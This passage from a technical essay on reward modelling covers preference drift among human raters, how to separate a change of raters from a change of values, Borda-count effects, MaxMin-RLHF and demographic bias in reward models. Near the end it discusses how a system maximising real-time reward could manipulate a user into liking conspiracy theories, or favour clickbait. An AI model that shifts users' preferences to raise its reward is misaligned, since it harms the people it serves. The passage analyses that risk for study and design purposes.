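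s² + 100 · (1 − s)²

to the penalty. Carrying the whole point in the date term costs 1, and carrying it in the raters' terms costs 100. The minimum is at s = 100/101, so 99% of the shift goes to the date. The model would present it as value change even if every new rater had held the same opinion for ten years.

If the developer penalises only the date term, the model puts the whole shift in the raters' terms, and it looks like a change in the rater population. The choice of penalty determines this result, so it is not evidence of whether the raters or their values changed. A penalty that pulls all raters toward a single mean in effect assumes that the new raters come from the same population as the old ones, which is what the developer wanted to find out. A neural network without an explicit penalty has a similar problem, because its starting values and learning rates influence which parameters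 move first.

### Raters who return

If some raters label in both rounds, a change of raters can be separated from a change of values. A returning rater has the same a_u in both rounds, so a change in that person's gap has to come from b₂. Once b₂ is known from the returning raters' labels, the new raters' own terms follow from the new raters' labels.

Suppose the cautious answer's share again falls from 68% to 52%, this time without the groups, and half of the labels in each round come from raters who took part in both. These returning raters pick the cautious answer 70% of the time in round 1 and 64% in round 2. The raters who left after round 1 picked it 66% of the time, and their replacements pick it 40% of the time, which gives the overall 68% and 52%.

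The returning raters moved by 6 points. If the raters who left would have moved by the same amount, they would now be at 60%, and value change accounts for 6 points of the overall fall. The other 10 points then come from replacing raters at 60% with raters at 40% for half of the labels.

But nobody knows what the raters who left would have picked. If their rate would have stayed at 66%, value change accounts for only 3 points and population change for 13. People who leave may differ from those who stay in ways that affect their choices. For instance, a rater who has come to disagree with the labelling guidelines is probably more likely to quit. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by paying some former raters to come back for one session.

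The number of returning raters also matters. If each labels this pair once per round, and the true rate falls from 80% to 70%, it takes about 150 raters to reduce the standard error of the change to 5 percentage points. This assumes that each person's two answers are independent, but people tend to repeat their answers, so somewhat fewer raters may be enough.

### The date, the starting date and experience

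Returning raters have also become more experienced. A rater's tenure is the time since that rater started, so

date = starting date + tenure.

The three can have separate effects. Attitudes to medical advice may change in society, which affects everyone at the same date. Raters may grow stricter with practice. And people whom the contractor hired in spring may differ from those it hired in autumn. Suppose each effect is a straight line. If the slope for tenure rises by c, the slope for the date falls by c, and the slope for the starting date rises by c, every prediction is unchanged, because

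c · (date − starting date) − c · date + c · starting date = 0.

More raters or more rounds don't help, since the equation holds for every label anyone could collect.

The returning Chatbot Arena voters whom Chen and colleagues tracked may have become harsher because everyone's expectations rose, or because each of them had by then seen many chatbot answers. If everyone's expectations rose, a new voter today would be as strict as the regulars, whereas if experience made the regulars harsher, a new voter would start out lenient. Later newcomers were stricter from the start than earlier ones, which practice on the site can't explain. However, they may have practised on chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been a different sort of person.

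#### How survey researchers meet the same problem

Survey researchers call this the age–period–cohort problem. A respondent's birth year plus their age gives the survey year, so researchers can't separate the linear effects of age, survey year and birth year. They usually assume that one of the effects is zero, or ask a question that doesn't require estimating all three.

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States could have grown because older people died and more accepting young adults took their place (generational replacement), or because people changed their minds. Baunach, in studies from 2011 and 2012, attributed about a third of the change to replacement and most of the rest to people within each generation becoming more accepting. This split requires only each respondent's birth year and the survey date, but it doesn't show whether people changed because the times did or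 because they were getting older.

Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, had a stronger design for studying changed minds because they used a nationally representative panel of Americans, with the same people interviewed three times between 2008 and 2016. They note that opinion moved too fast for replacement to be the only cause. For example, if 2% of adults were replaced each year, and the newcomers' support was 40 points higher than that of the people they replaced, replacement would raise overall support by only 0.8 points a year.

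A developer can't use that argument, since a labelling contractor may replace half its staff in a few months. In the worked example, the change in rater mix alone moved the share by about 10 points in a year. The speed of a shift in a rater pool is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* gives generational replacement more weight than Baunach does. It fits a model in which replacement is the only possible source of a steady trend. On many issues, including whether homosexuality is justifiable, the model reproduces a considerable part of the trend across countries. The countries and questions differ from Baunach's, so the results don't directly conflict. However, the model would also fit if ageing and the times shifted opinions by equal amounts in opposite directions. The assumption that only replacement can produce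 a steady trend therefore plays the same role as the penalty on the rater terms.

*Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* reports 11 yearly surveys from 2014 to 2024. Younger generations were less prejudiced throughout. Prejudice fell at a similar rate in every generation of women, and it also fell in most generations of men. The overall decline therefore came both from younger generations replacing older ones and from people changing their minds. The parallel declines look like an effect of the times, but each generation also aged a year between surveys, so a steady effect of ageing would produce the same pattern.

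#### What can break the tie

Nonlinear effects are easier to separate. If all raters become more cautious in the week after a news story about painkillers, whether they started last month or last year, the date is the likely cause. If each rater's judgments shift during their first 500 labels and then stay stable, the likely cause is practice.

A developer can also keep the starting date from being tied to who the raters are by recruiting them all at once and deciding at random who starts in January and who starts in June. The two groups then have the same preferences on average. In June, any difference between them beyond chance comes from tenure, and comparing the June starters' first labels with the January starters' first labels shows the effect of the date. Some June starters might drop out while they wait, which would bring back part of the problem. Still, the precaution takes little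 extra effort for a developer who already plans to hire in stages.

### Returning users on Netflix

Recommender systems have used the rater's identity and the date together on a large scale. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) modelled more than 100 million dated film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Customers rated on 40 different days on average, so nearly all the ratings came from people who rated on more than one day.

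The model starts from an average rating and adds a term for the film and one for the user. Both can vary with time. Films change slowly, so each film gets a separate adjustment for every ten weeks or so. For user u on day t, the term is

b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_{u,t}.

Here b_u is how generous the user normally is, and α_u is a trend in that generosity. dev_u(t) measures how far day t is before or after the user's average rating date. Koren raised this distance to the power 0.4, so the trend flattens further from that date. The last term, b_{u,t}, applies to a single day.

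The table gives the error on later ratings by the same users, in stars, as Koren allowed more of these terms to vary.

| What can change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films | 0.9771 |
| Films, and a trend for each user | 0.9731 |
| Films, a trend for each user, and single days | 0.9605 |

Modelling changes in users helped more than modelling changes in films, and the single-day term helped about three times as much as the trend. Many of the differences between a user's ratings in March and in May were therefore temporary. Koren suggests that a day's ratings may reflect the user's mood, the other films rated that day, or another member of the household using the account, so even a stable account code may not stand for one person.

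These terms describe only how generous a user is, so like the offsets in PEBS they don't affect a choice between two responses. But Koren also gave each user a learned vector for taste and let every number in it change over time by the same formula. With 50 numbers per user, the full time-dependent model reduced the error from 0.8952 to 0.8824, and with only 10 it beat a plain model with 200. A reward model would need a changing taste vector, because a change in someone's taste can reverse a choice between two answers. This vector is also the hardest part to learn, since the change is spread over many numbers and each user supplies few ratings.

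Koren also tried giving old ratings exponentially less weight, as NS-DPO does with preference labels. Predictions improved as the decay became slower and were best with no decay. Users changed, but most of their old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped the model learn which films appeal to the same people. Two films that someone loved in the same week of 2001 are still similar, even if that person now prefers something else. Son and colleagues got the opposite result, but they had designed the drift in their data to be large and to affect all the labels. Real preference labels may be more like the Netflix ratings, particularly when each rater has given few labels.

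#### The jump of early 2004

In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered three explanations: Netflix had become better at matching people with films, people had started using the stars differently, or newer customers were less discerning than the early ones.

The third possible explanation is population change. Koren rejected it because customers who had been rating since before 2003 also showed a strong jump.

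Koren examined the other two by splitting the model's predictions into a part that depends on how well a user and a film match and a part that doesn't. The matching part rose steadily from early 2004, while the other part jumped once and then levelled off. So people were increasingly rating films that suited them. Something had also changed how they used the scale, but Koren couldn't say what. A developer who saw only the average rating might have concluded that people liked films more than before.

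The model doesn't solve the problem of tenure, because a user's trend α_u covers every steady change in that user, including practice at rating films.

### When the responses change too

The steady rise in the matching part came from a change in which films people rated. A similar problem arises with preference labels when a newer chatbot writes the responses, as in Meta's later batches. A better direct answer in round 2 could cause the fall from 68% to 52% even if the raters and their values stayed the same.

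Anchor items, which are identical prompts and responses that raters label again in several rounds, prevent this confusion. Koren's data had none, because it included only each user's most recent rating of a film. That is sensible for predicting the next rating, but the discarded ratings were the only direct evidence of a person changing their mind about a film.

Anchor items are most useful if both returning and new raters label them. In the example with returning raters, that group went from 70% to 64% on the same pair, which is value change. In round 2, the newcomers were at 40% on that pair, 24 points below the returning raters. Both groups compared the same two answers on the same day, so this gap shows how much the two sets of people differ.

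#### Counting the direction of the changes

If a rater picks the cautious answer 80% of the time, their choices in two rounds will differ 32% of the time even if their preferences haven't changed. If the probability drops to 70% by the second round, the choices will differ 38% of the time. That is a rise of only six percentage points, so a developer who tracked only disagreement would probably miss the change.

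The direction of the changes is more informative. With no drift, 16% of answers switch from cautious to direct and 16% switch the other way. With drift, 24% switch from cautious to direct and 14% switch the other way, which produces the 10-point fall.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used hidden repeats on a small scale. Its two annotators judged, among other things, whether examples were annoying, and their batches included 80 repeated examples. One annotator kept the earlier label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The first annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" to something else four times, which suggests no drift in either direction.

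The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. This annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers had also risen, from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The study found no significant drift in the repeats, but its test needs at least six changes, all in one direction, to pass the usual 5% threshold. Most repeats get the same label again and add no information about drift, so a developer needs many more than 80 to detect a small shift.

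#### Limits of anchor items

Raters may remember an item and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, which hides real changes. Waiting longer between labelling rounds reduces this problem but leaves more time for other things to change. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person marked the stages of a conflict in several texts, then marked them again months later. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, partly because neighbouring stages are easy to confuse, and the person often started a stage one step earlier or later than before. This is a change in how the person applied the labels and shouldn't be read as a new view of the texts.

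A developer can measure this kind of noise by repeating some items both within a round and between rounds, as Keswani and colleagues did with their kidney comparisons. If answers differ as often within one afternoon as across six months, and the switches in each direction balance out, there is no evidence of lasting change.

The items around an anchor may also affect how raters judge it. Koren mentions that people rate films relative to others they have rated at about the same time. Raters may likewise judge an anchor pair from last year more harshly when it appears among this year's responses. If the two answers are of similar quality, both would get lower ratings, so this matters more for ratings than for choices between them.

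### Raters who are tired or under strain

Even when a returning rater's answer to an anchor item shifts consistently, the cause may be stress rather than a change of values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions can change what raters reward. People who have spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the share of those labels favouring one response by δ, the overall share rises by f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward for a pair on which raters were evenly divided.

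Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this shift if the strain pushes them all the same way. Raters who share a contractor, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts may also make similar errors, so a large workforce can provide less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

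All these figures are illustrative, and the paper presents its idea as a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and no one has shown that strain altered preference labels.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) provides some direct evidence about attention, from a task with right answers. It examines CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small images in sequence. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce only one or two such cases, so most of the 18 drops are probably real. But those 18 are fewer than 1% of the workers, and labelling images for one session is much less demanding than judging long answers all year.

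Timestamps can help to identify tiredness, because a tired rater should recover after a break, whereas a rater who has changed their mind should keep giving the new answer. Koren's single-day term uses this difference, but it would not detect strain that lasts for months, which is the kind Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss. To detect that, a developer would need to compare raters who had different workloads on the same date, and the records of who saw which prompts are rarely available.

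### What public datasets record

These designs need records of up to four things: the rater's identity, the rater's group, the date, and repeat labels on identical items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably include rater codes. A dataset with timestamps but no rater codes permits only the date-only model, which can't separate a change of raters from a change of values.

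Datasets built to study disagreement tend to have the opposite strengths. PRISM, the set of chatbot conversations that Raj used, has participant codes and demographic attributes, and Raj could sort each person's ratings into earlier and later ones. But participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people judged the same responses. The toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, used in jury learning, and DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that raters from different backgrounds judged for safety, both have rater codes, groups and several raters per item. Both are good for measuring how people differ, but none of the three datasets includes repeat judgments of the same items by the same people months later.

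The datasets with real repeats cover other subjects or short periods. Keswani and colleagues' kidney comparisons include returning raters and repeated comparisons, but span only about two weeks. CIFAR-10H records the order of each worker's answers and the response times, but only within a single session. The Netflix data contain six years of dated ratings by returning users, but no demographic groups or repeated ratings. A developer who wants to separate a change of raters from a change of values in preference labels will probably have to collect new data, and the main expense is bringing raters back.

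The table lists the designs in order of the data they require.

| Design | Data required | What it separates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | Date of each label | Nothing; it detects that labels moved | A change in hiring looks like a change over time |
| Group only | Rater's group | The part of a shift due to the mix of recorded groups | Value change remains as error |
| Group and date, with a separate change for each group | Both, with enough labels from each group in each round | The recorded mix from changes within groups | A changed mix of unrecorded subgroups looks like value change |
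| Identity and date, no returning raters | Rater code and date | Nothing; the penalty chooses the split | Predictions stay accurate, so the error is invisible |
| Identity and date, with returning raters | The same, with people who label in several rounds | New raters from changed judgements | Those who left may have changed differently; date and tenure remain mixed |
| Returning raters and anchor items | The same, with identical pairs in each round | Changed responses from changed judgements | Raters remember items; small sets miss small shifts |
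| All of these, with random starting dates | One pool of recruits who start at different times | The effect of the date from that of practice | Recruits drop out while waiting; lasting strain can still pass for value change |

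## Which rater and date should the model assume when its users are unknown?

A rater-conditioned model, r(x, y, u), needs a value for the rater u before it can score an answer. Most chatbot users never labelled any data, so the developer has to choose whose judgement the model uses for them.

An obvious solution is to predict every rater's choice and average the predictions. If rater u supplied a share π(u) of the training labels, the averaged prediction for the cautious headache answer is

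Σ_u π(u) · σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u)).

If the model fits every rater well, this sum is the share of training labels that favour the cautious answer. But an ordinary reward model, r(x, y), learns that share too, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows for labels from several groups. If six raters in ten always prefer the cautious answer and four never do, both models predict a 60% chance that it is preferred.

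If a developer trains a model on each rater's identity and then averages its predictions over the training mix of raters, the average estimates the same number as a model trained without identities. With limited data, it may be somewhat more accurate, as it was for the Gab posts. To change the target, the developer has to change the weights π(u) or learn something about the user.

The developer can also change the raters' weights by accident. If nurses label most of the medical prompts, an ordinary reward model learns mainly their preferences on those prompts. Averaging the conditioned model's predictions over raters, weighted by each rater's share of all labels, gives the nurses less weight on medical prompts.

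### What a model without rater inputs averages

The two approaches can also differ when there are more than two responses, because one score per response can't always reproduce the average share on every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the ordinary model learns instead in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity or the month of the label.

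Given unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses.

Suppose there is a third headache answer, a blunt one that gives the doses but doesn't list who should avoid the drugs. Of ten raters, six rank the answers cautious, direct, blunt, from best to worst. The other four rank them direct, blunt, cautious. All ten always choose according to their ranking.

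| Answer | Wins against cautious | Wins against direct | Wins against blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Direct | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The direct answer has the highest average, although 60% of raters prefer the cautious one to it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares scores the direct answer about 0.3 points higher than the cautious one, so it predicts that only 42% of raters would prefer the cautious answer. Averaging a rater-conditioned model's predictions over raters would give the correct 60%. Rater inputs therefore improve this prediction, but they don't determine which answer should win, because most raters prefer the cautious answer to the direct one, yet no rater ranks the direct answer last.

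Without the blunt answer, the cautious one would have ranked first. The reward model's ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which bad answers the developer collected. This dependence also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out is a known weakness of Borda count. If the six cautious raters pretended to like the direct answer least, its average would fall to 40% and the cautious answer would rank first.

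There is still a reasonable case for keeping the training mix, which requires no extra work. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model that keeps it ranks responses by their average value to people if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. This condition fails when a minority cares much more than everyone else about one response. They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Its customers are mostly well off, and most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. The omission may keep some low-income students from going to college, while it only spares the majority a little reading.

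### An example in which the rules disagree

Let A be an answer that leaves out the grant and B one that mentions it. Suppose 70% of users prefer A by a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. Users in the majority then pick A 73.1% of the time, and those in the minority pick A 4.7% of the time.

The table shows which answer each of four rules selects. The last column gives the minority size at which the rule would rank the two answers equally.

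| Rule | Result | Choice | Minority share at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one vote per user | 70% for A | A | 50% |
| Average choice probability | 52.6% for A | A | 34% |
| Average reward gap | 0.2 points for B | B | 25% |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | Lowest reward is −0.5 with B and −1.5 with A | B | None |

(For the last row, each group's rewards for the two answers average zero.)

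An ordinary reward model learns the average choice probability if the raters resemble the users. Li and colleagues' generic user is trained on the same pooled choices, so it also favours A, by about 0.1 points. A developer might instead, just as reasonably, define the average user as the mean of all the rater vectors. If the reward is the inner product of the user's vector and the response's features, this gives the average reward gap, which favours B.

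Gordon and colleagues defend a stated jury because it makes explicit whose labels count, and because the developer can revise it without collecting a new dataset when the community or the culture changes. If the jury gives half its seats to the minority, the average choice probability for A falls to 38.9% and B wins, but stating the jury's composition doesn't show that half is the right share.

Matching the jury to the people who will use the chatbot, as in the weighting that Eckman and colleagues tested, is easier to defend, but it requires a good estimate of who they are. If the minority's real share is 35% instead of 30%, the average choice probability for A is 49.2%, so an error of five percentage points would reverse the decision.

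### Why a larger gap may not mean a stronger preference

The average reward gap favours B because it gives a gap of 3 three times the weight of a gap of 1. Binary choices don't justify this weighting, because a rater's gap measures how consistently that rater picks one answer, which depends on both how much they care and how noisy their choices are.

Let d_u be how much better answer A really is for person u, and let s_u be the amount of noise in that person's choices. Then

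P(u picks A) = σ(d_u / s_u).

Labels depend only on the ratio d_u / s_u, so someone with d = 3 and s = 1 makes the same choices as someone with d = 0.5 and s = 1/6. The minority in the example may strongly prefer B, or may prefer it only slightly but read carefully. If B is only 0.5 better for them, and the majority's gap of 1 is accurate, the average difference favours A by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

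For people who always pick the same answer, the data don't even determine the ratio. Raising the gap from 5 to 50 improves the fit slightly, so the penalty on large parameters determines the gap at which training stops.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose everybody always picks the answer they prefer. If B is better for the minority by 2, the average favours A by 0.1. If B is better for them by 3, the average favours B by 0.2. The labels are the same in both cases, and a column of rater codes wouldn't distinguish them. Numerical ratings contain more information, but people use rating scales differently, as Raj found with PRISM.

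Averaging choice probabilities avoids part of the problem because no one can contribute less than 0 or more than 1. Borda count similarly replaces the value a person places on a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses. This prevents a small group with extreme preferences from deciding everything, an outcome Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a real danger. It also means that the preference of a student who badly needs to hear about the grant counts for little more than that of a student who finds it mildly useful.

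### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues argue for choosing the chatbot that gives the worst-off group the highest expected reward. They take this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, requires data on which labels came from the same person, but not on anyone's demographic group.

The method starts with several reward models, one for each group of raters the developer expects. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's labels, then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps. Once the assignments stop changing, it trains the chatbot. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original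 chatbot.

In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. The researchers first checked how well a single reward model served each group as the mix of the two groups became more uneven.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
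| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance. Chatbots trained on such mixes also did poorly for the minority. With a 10:1 mix, the chatbot beat the original model in 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while the MaxMin chatbot did so in 60%. But MaxMin seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so it is fairer to compare it with a chatbot trained using a single reward model on a 1:1 mix, which reached 52%. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin beat that chatbot for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, any one of these differences could be chance, but their consistent direction is encouraging.

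In a smaller test, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The chatbot trained on a single reward wrote long, positive reviews, while the MaxMin chatbot wrote short, positive ones. This is the best case for the rule because one review can please both groups, whereas a response must either mention the Pell Grant or leave it out.

The rule also compares the groups' reward levels, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine. In the example, B wins because the minority's reward for A is −1.5. Adding 4 to both of the minority's rewards gives 2.5 for A and 5.5 for B without changing any predicted choices. The majority is then worst off whichever answer the chatbot gives, so the rule picks A. A developer could sensibly set each group's zero at its average reward for the original chatbot's responses, but the result would still depend on that convention.

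A trained chatbot can also vary its answers. With the zeros used in the table, giving A half the time and B the other half would bring each group's average reward to 0, which is better for the worst-off group than always giving B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that needs no record of the raters. Their model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response, which is wide if hidden context seems to affect the labels. The developer then uses a very low percentile as the score. They trained the model on a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness, with no indication of which was which, and tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the better of two cautious versions. Accuracy on helpfulness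 fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the low percentile, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low percentile. However, this rule penalises any answer that divides people, including both of the original headache answers.

### The price of changing the mix

Giving a group more weight than its share of the labels makes the estimates less precise. With the survey researchers' weights, P_g / S_g for group g, the effective sample size as a fraction of all labels is

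1 / Σ_g (P_g² / S_g).

Suppose a group supplied 5% of the labels and the developer wants it to count for 50%. Its labels get a weight of 10 and all the others a weight of about 0.53. The effective sample size is then 1/(0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95), or 19% of the actual number of labels. For a dataset of 10,000 labels, that is about 1,900, and standard errors are 2.3 times larger than with equal weights.

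Smaller changes are much cheaper. Raising the group to 10% leaves 95% of the sample size, and raising it to 20% leaves 68%.

Nearly all the loss of precision comes from having only 500 labels from the smaller group. However many labels the developer collected from everyone else, the effective sample size would stay below 2,000. Collecting 950 labels from each group would have given the same precision as the 10,000 weighted labels. A developer who expects to change the mix should therefore recruit raters for the new mix in advance.

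A group-conditioned model doesn't avoid this loss if it learns each group's preferences separately. It can reduce the loss by learning what the groups have in common from all the labels, but then the majority's labels partly determine its predictions for the minority. Shrinkage has the same drawback. If the developer also gives old labels less weight, the losses compound. With γ = 0.95 over 100 time steps and a stable mix of raters, the 19% falls to about 7%, or roughly 730 of the 10,000 labels.

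### Guessing the user's group from the prompt

A developer could guess each user's group instead of choosing one mix for everybody. Some people mention their age or sex in a prompt, and others reveal something through their name or dialect. The model could estimate the probability P(g | x) that the user belongs to group g, predict each group's choice, and average the predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

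An ordinary reward model may fit its scores to the kind of user a prompt suggests without being designed to, because the prompt is one of its inputs. If mostly women labelled the prompts that mention being a woman, the model can learn women's preferences for those prompts. It can also learn stereotypes, or associations with no bearing on what the user wants.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before otherwise identical responses. One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored the "woman" version higher than the "man" version about 90% of the time. When the better response began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell 9 points from about 79%. The reward models they built from seven different language models all had similar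 biases. But the statements were in the responses, as if the adviser were describing themselves, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a reward model treats information about the user.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in whether the person was Black or white, or female or male. On average, the reward was 0.24 points higher under the white and male prompts. That constant difference doesn't affect the usual chatbot training, which compares responses to the same prompt.

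The reward model scored responses that a chatbot had written for the male prompt 0.38 points higher under that prompt than under the female one. It scored responses written for the female prompt only 0.09 points higher under the male prompt. Changing the sex in the prompt therefore shifted the gap between the two kinds of response by about 0.29 points, enough to turn an even choice between them into a 57% preference for one. For race, the shift was about 0.18 points. Training on this reward teaches the chatbot to answer differently depending on the sex or race in the prompt.

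Users from different groups should sometimes get different answers, for instance when sex affects a medical risk. Demir and colleagues built a dataset of 2,582 pairs of prompts and had a language model judge whether the user's attribute should change the answer. The model's answer was yes for 379 pairs, no for 1,737, and that either approach was reasonable for the rest. On prompts like these, a developer who adjusts every answer to the user's apparent group would usually do so without a good reason.

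The guess is also unreliable. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how three chatbots' advice changed when the prompt contained a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement of race or gender. The changes across prompts had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same kind of cue indicated a Black user in one case and a white user in the other, but only about 0.66 when two different kinds of cue indicated the same race. The pattern of changes therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it indicated. The study tested chatbots, not reward models, but a reward model built on a similar language model may well react to cues in the same way.

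Telling a reward model which group to represent doesn't seem to work either. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores that seven reward models gave to answers on opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Mostly the same groups matched best across the models, and prompting the models to favour a target group didn't overcome these tendencies. None of the seven was trained on labels marked with the rater's group, so a model that was might respond better. But even knowing a user's group helps little in predicting their individual preferences, as the experiments of Orlikowski and colleagues showed, and guessing the group helps less.

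### Which date should stand for the present?

Today's date is later than the date of every training label. A model that takes the date as an input therefore has to extrapolate whenever somebody uses it.

Suppose again that 80% of raters pick the cautious headache answer in January and 40% in December, and that the reward gap fell steadily from 1.39 to −0.41, or by about 0.16 points a month. If this trend continues, only 20% will pick the cautious answer the following June, and about 9% the December after that. If preferences have settled, the figure will still be 40%. The labels fit both futures equally well. The developer can hold out the last few months of labels and test whether following the trend predicts them better than assuming no change, but a trend that has lasted until December may still stop in January.

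Using the date of the newest labels is the safer default, though this date also becomes outdated after release. With γ = 0.95, weekly time steps and a long history, the average label is 19 weeks old when the developer trains the model and 71 weeks old a year after release. Equally weighted labels from the 100 weeks before training would by then be about 102 weeks old on average. The weighted labels' average age is now 70% of that, compared with less than 40% at training, while the weighting still reduces the effective sample size by as much as before.

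Retraining on new labels keeps the model current, but the developer still has to decide whether to follow the newest preferences. This resembles the choice between the 70% and the 30% of users. If a person preferred one answer for most of the year and now prefers the other, the developer has to weigh the earlier preference against the later one, again without a common scale.

### When the AI system caused the change

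A chatbot can change its users' preferences, so the choice of date also affects what the chatbot has an incentive to do. Carroll and colleagues formalize this.

They write θ_t for everything about a person at time t that affects their judgement, including beliefs, tastes and emotions. R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. Over H steps, an AI system could try to maximise any of these totals:

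| Objective | What it maximises | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ_t R_θ₀(step t) | The person's at the start |
| Real-time reward | Σ_t R_θ_t(step t) | The person's at each moment |
| Final reward | Σ_t R_θ_H(step t) | The person's at the end |

Freezing a reward model at release approximates the initial reward. If the developer instead retrains the model regularly and keeps its date input set to the present, the result approximates the real-time reward. Asking people to judge a conversation after it ends resembles the final reward.

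Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100, but seeing it makes him like them, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps, the real-time total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is higher than the total for leaving him alone. The policy that maximizes this total therefore makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

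A time-conditioned reward model would describe Bob accurately at every date, penalising conspiracy theories in January and favouring them in December. But the date doesn't show why his preferences changed, so the model would treat a preference that the chatbot created the same as one that Bob reached by himself. Returning raters and anchor items would confirm that Bob's values had changed, but not what caused the change.

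Freezing the reward at the first date doesn't reliably prevent this. If Bob already likes conspiracy theories when the developer collects the labels, the system is rewarded for keeping him that way, and for winning him back if he changes his mind. Retraining may not help, because Bob would confirm that he likes what he sees. Using the initial reward can also push people away from their first preferences. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

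Shortening the period over which the system maximises reward removes some of these incentives, since influence often takes time to increase reward. But a system that maximises only the next step's reward would still choose clickbait, because the click is immediate and the loss of trust comes later.

Another option is to use the preferences people would have had without the chatbot. The reward would then follow ordinary changes in society but not those the chatbot caused. This would also give up any chance of the chatbot improving people's judgement, for instance by teaching them something. A developer could estimate these preferences by collecting labels from people who don't use chatbots. However, such people probably differ from users in other ways, and the developer would have to separate the chatbot's influence from those differences.

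Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which the system may act only if its behaviour scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The test only compares scores from the same reward function, so unlike MaxMin it doesn't need a common scale. A developer could apply the same test to groups of users and replace a default answer only with one that no group likes less. In the Pell Grant example, the default answer would stay, whichever it was, and in Bob's case the only behaviour that passes is leaving him alone.

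## Can the model learn a new user from a few labels, and at what cost?

A developer can ask a new user to compare a few pairs of answers rather than guess whose preferences the user shares. The reward model takes those comparisons as an extra input in place of a rater code. It infers the user's preferences from them, so it can serve people who never labelled any training data.

### Shared features and personal weights

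*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* assumes that people judge answers by the same features and differ only in how much each feature matters to them. The reward for user u is

r(x, y, u) = Σ_k w_k(u) · φ_k(x, y),

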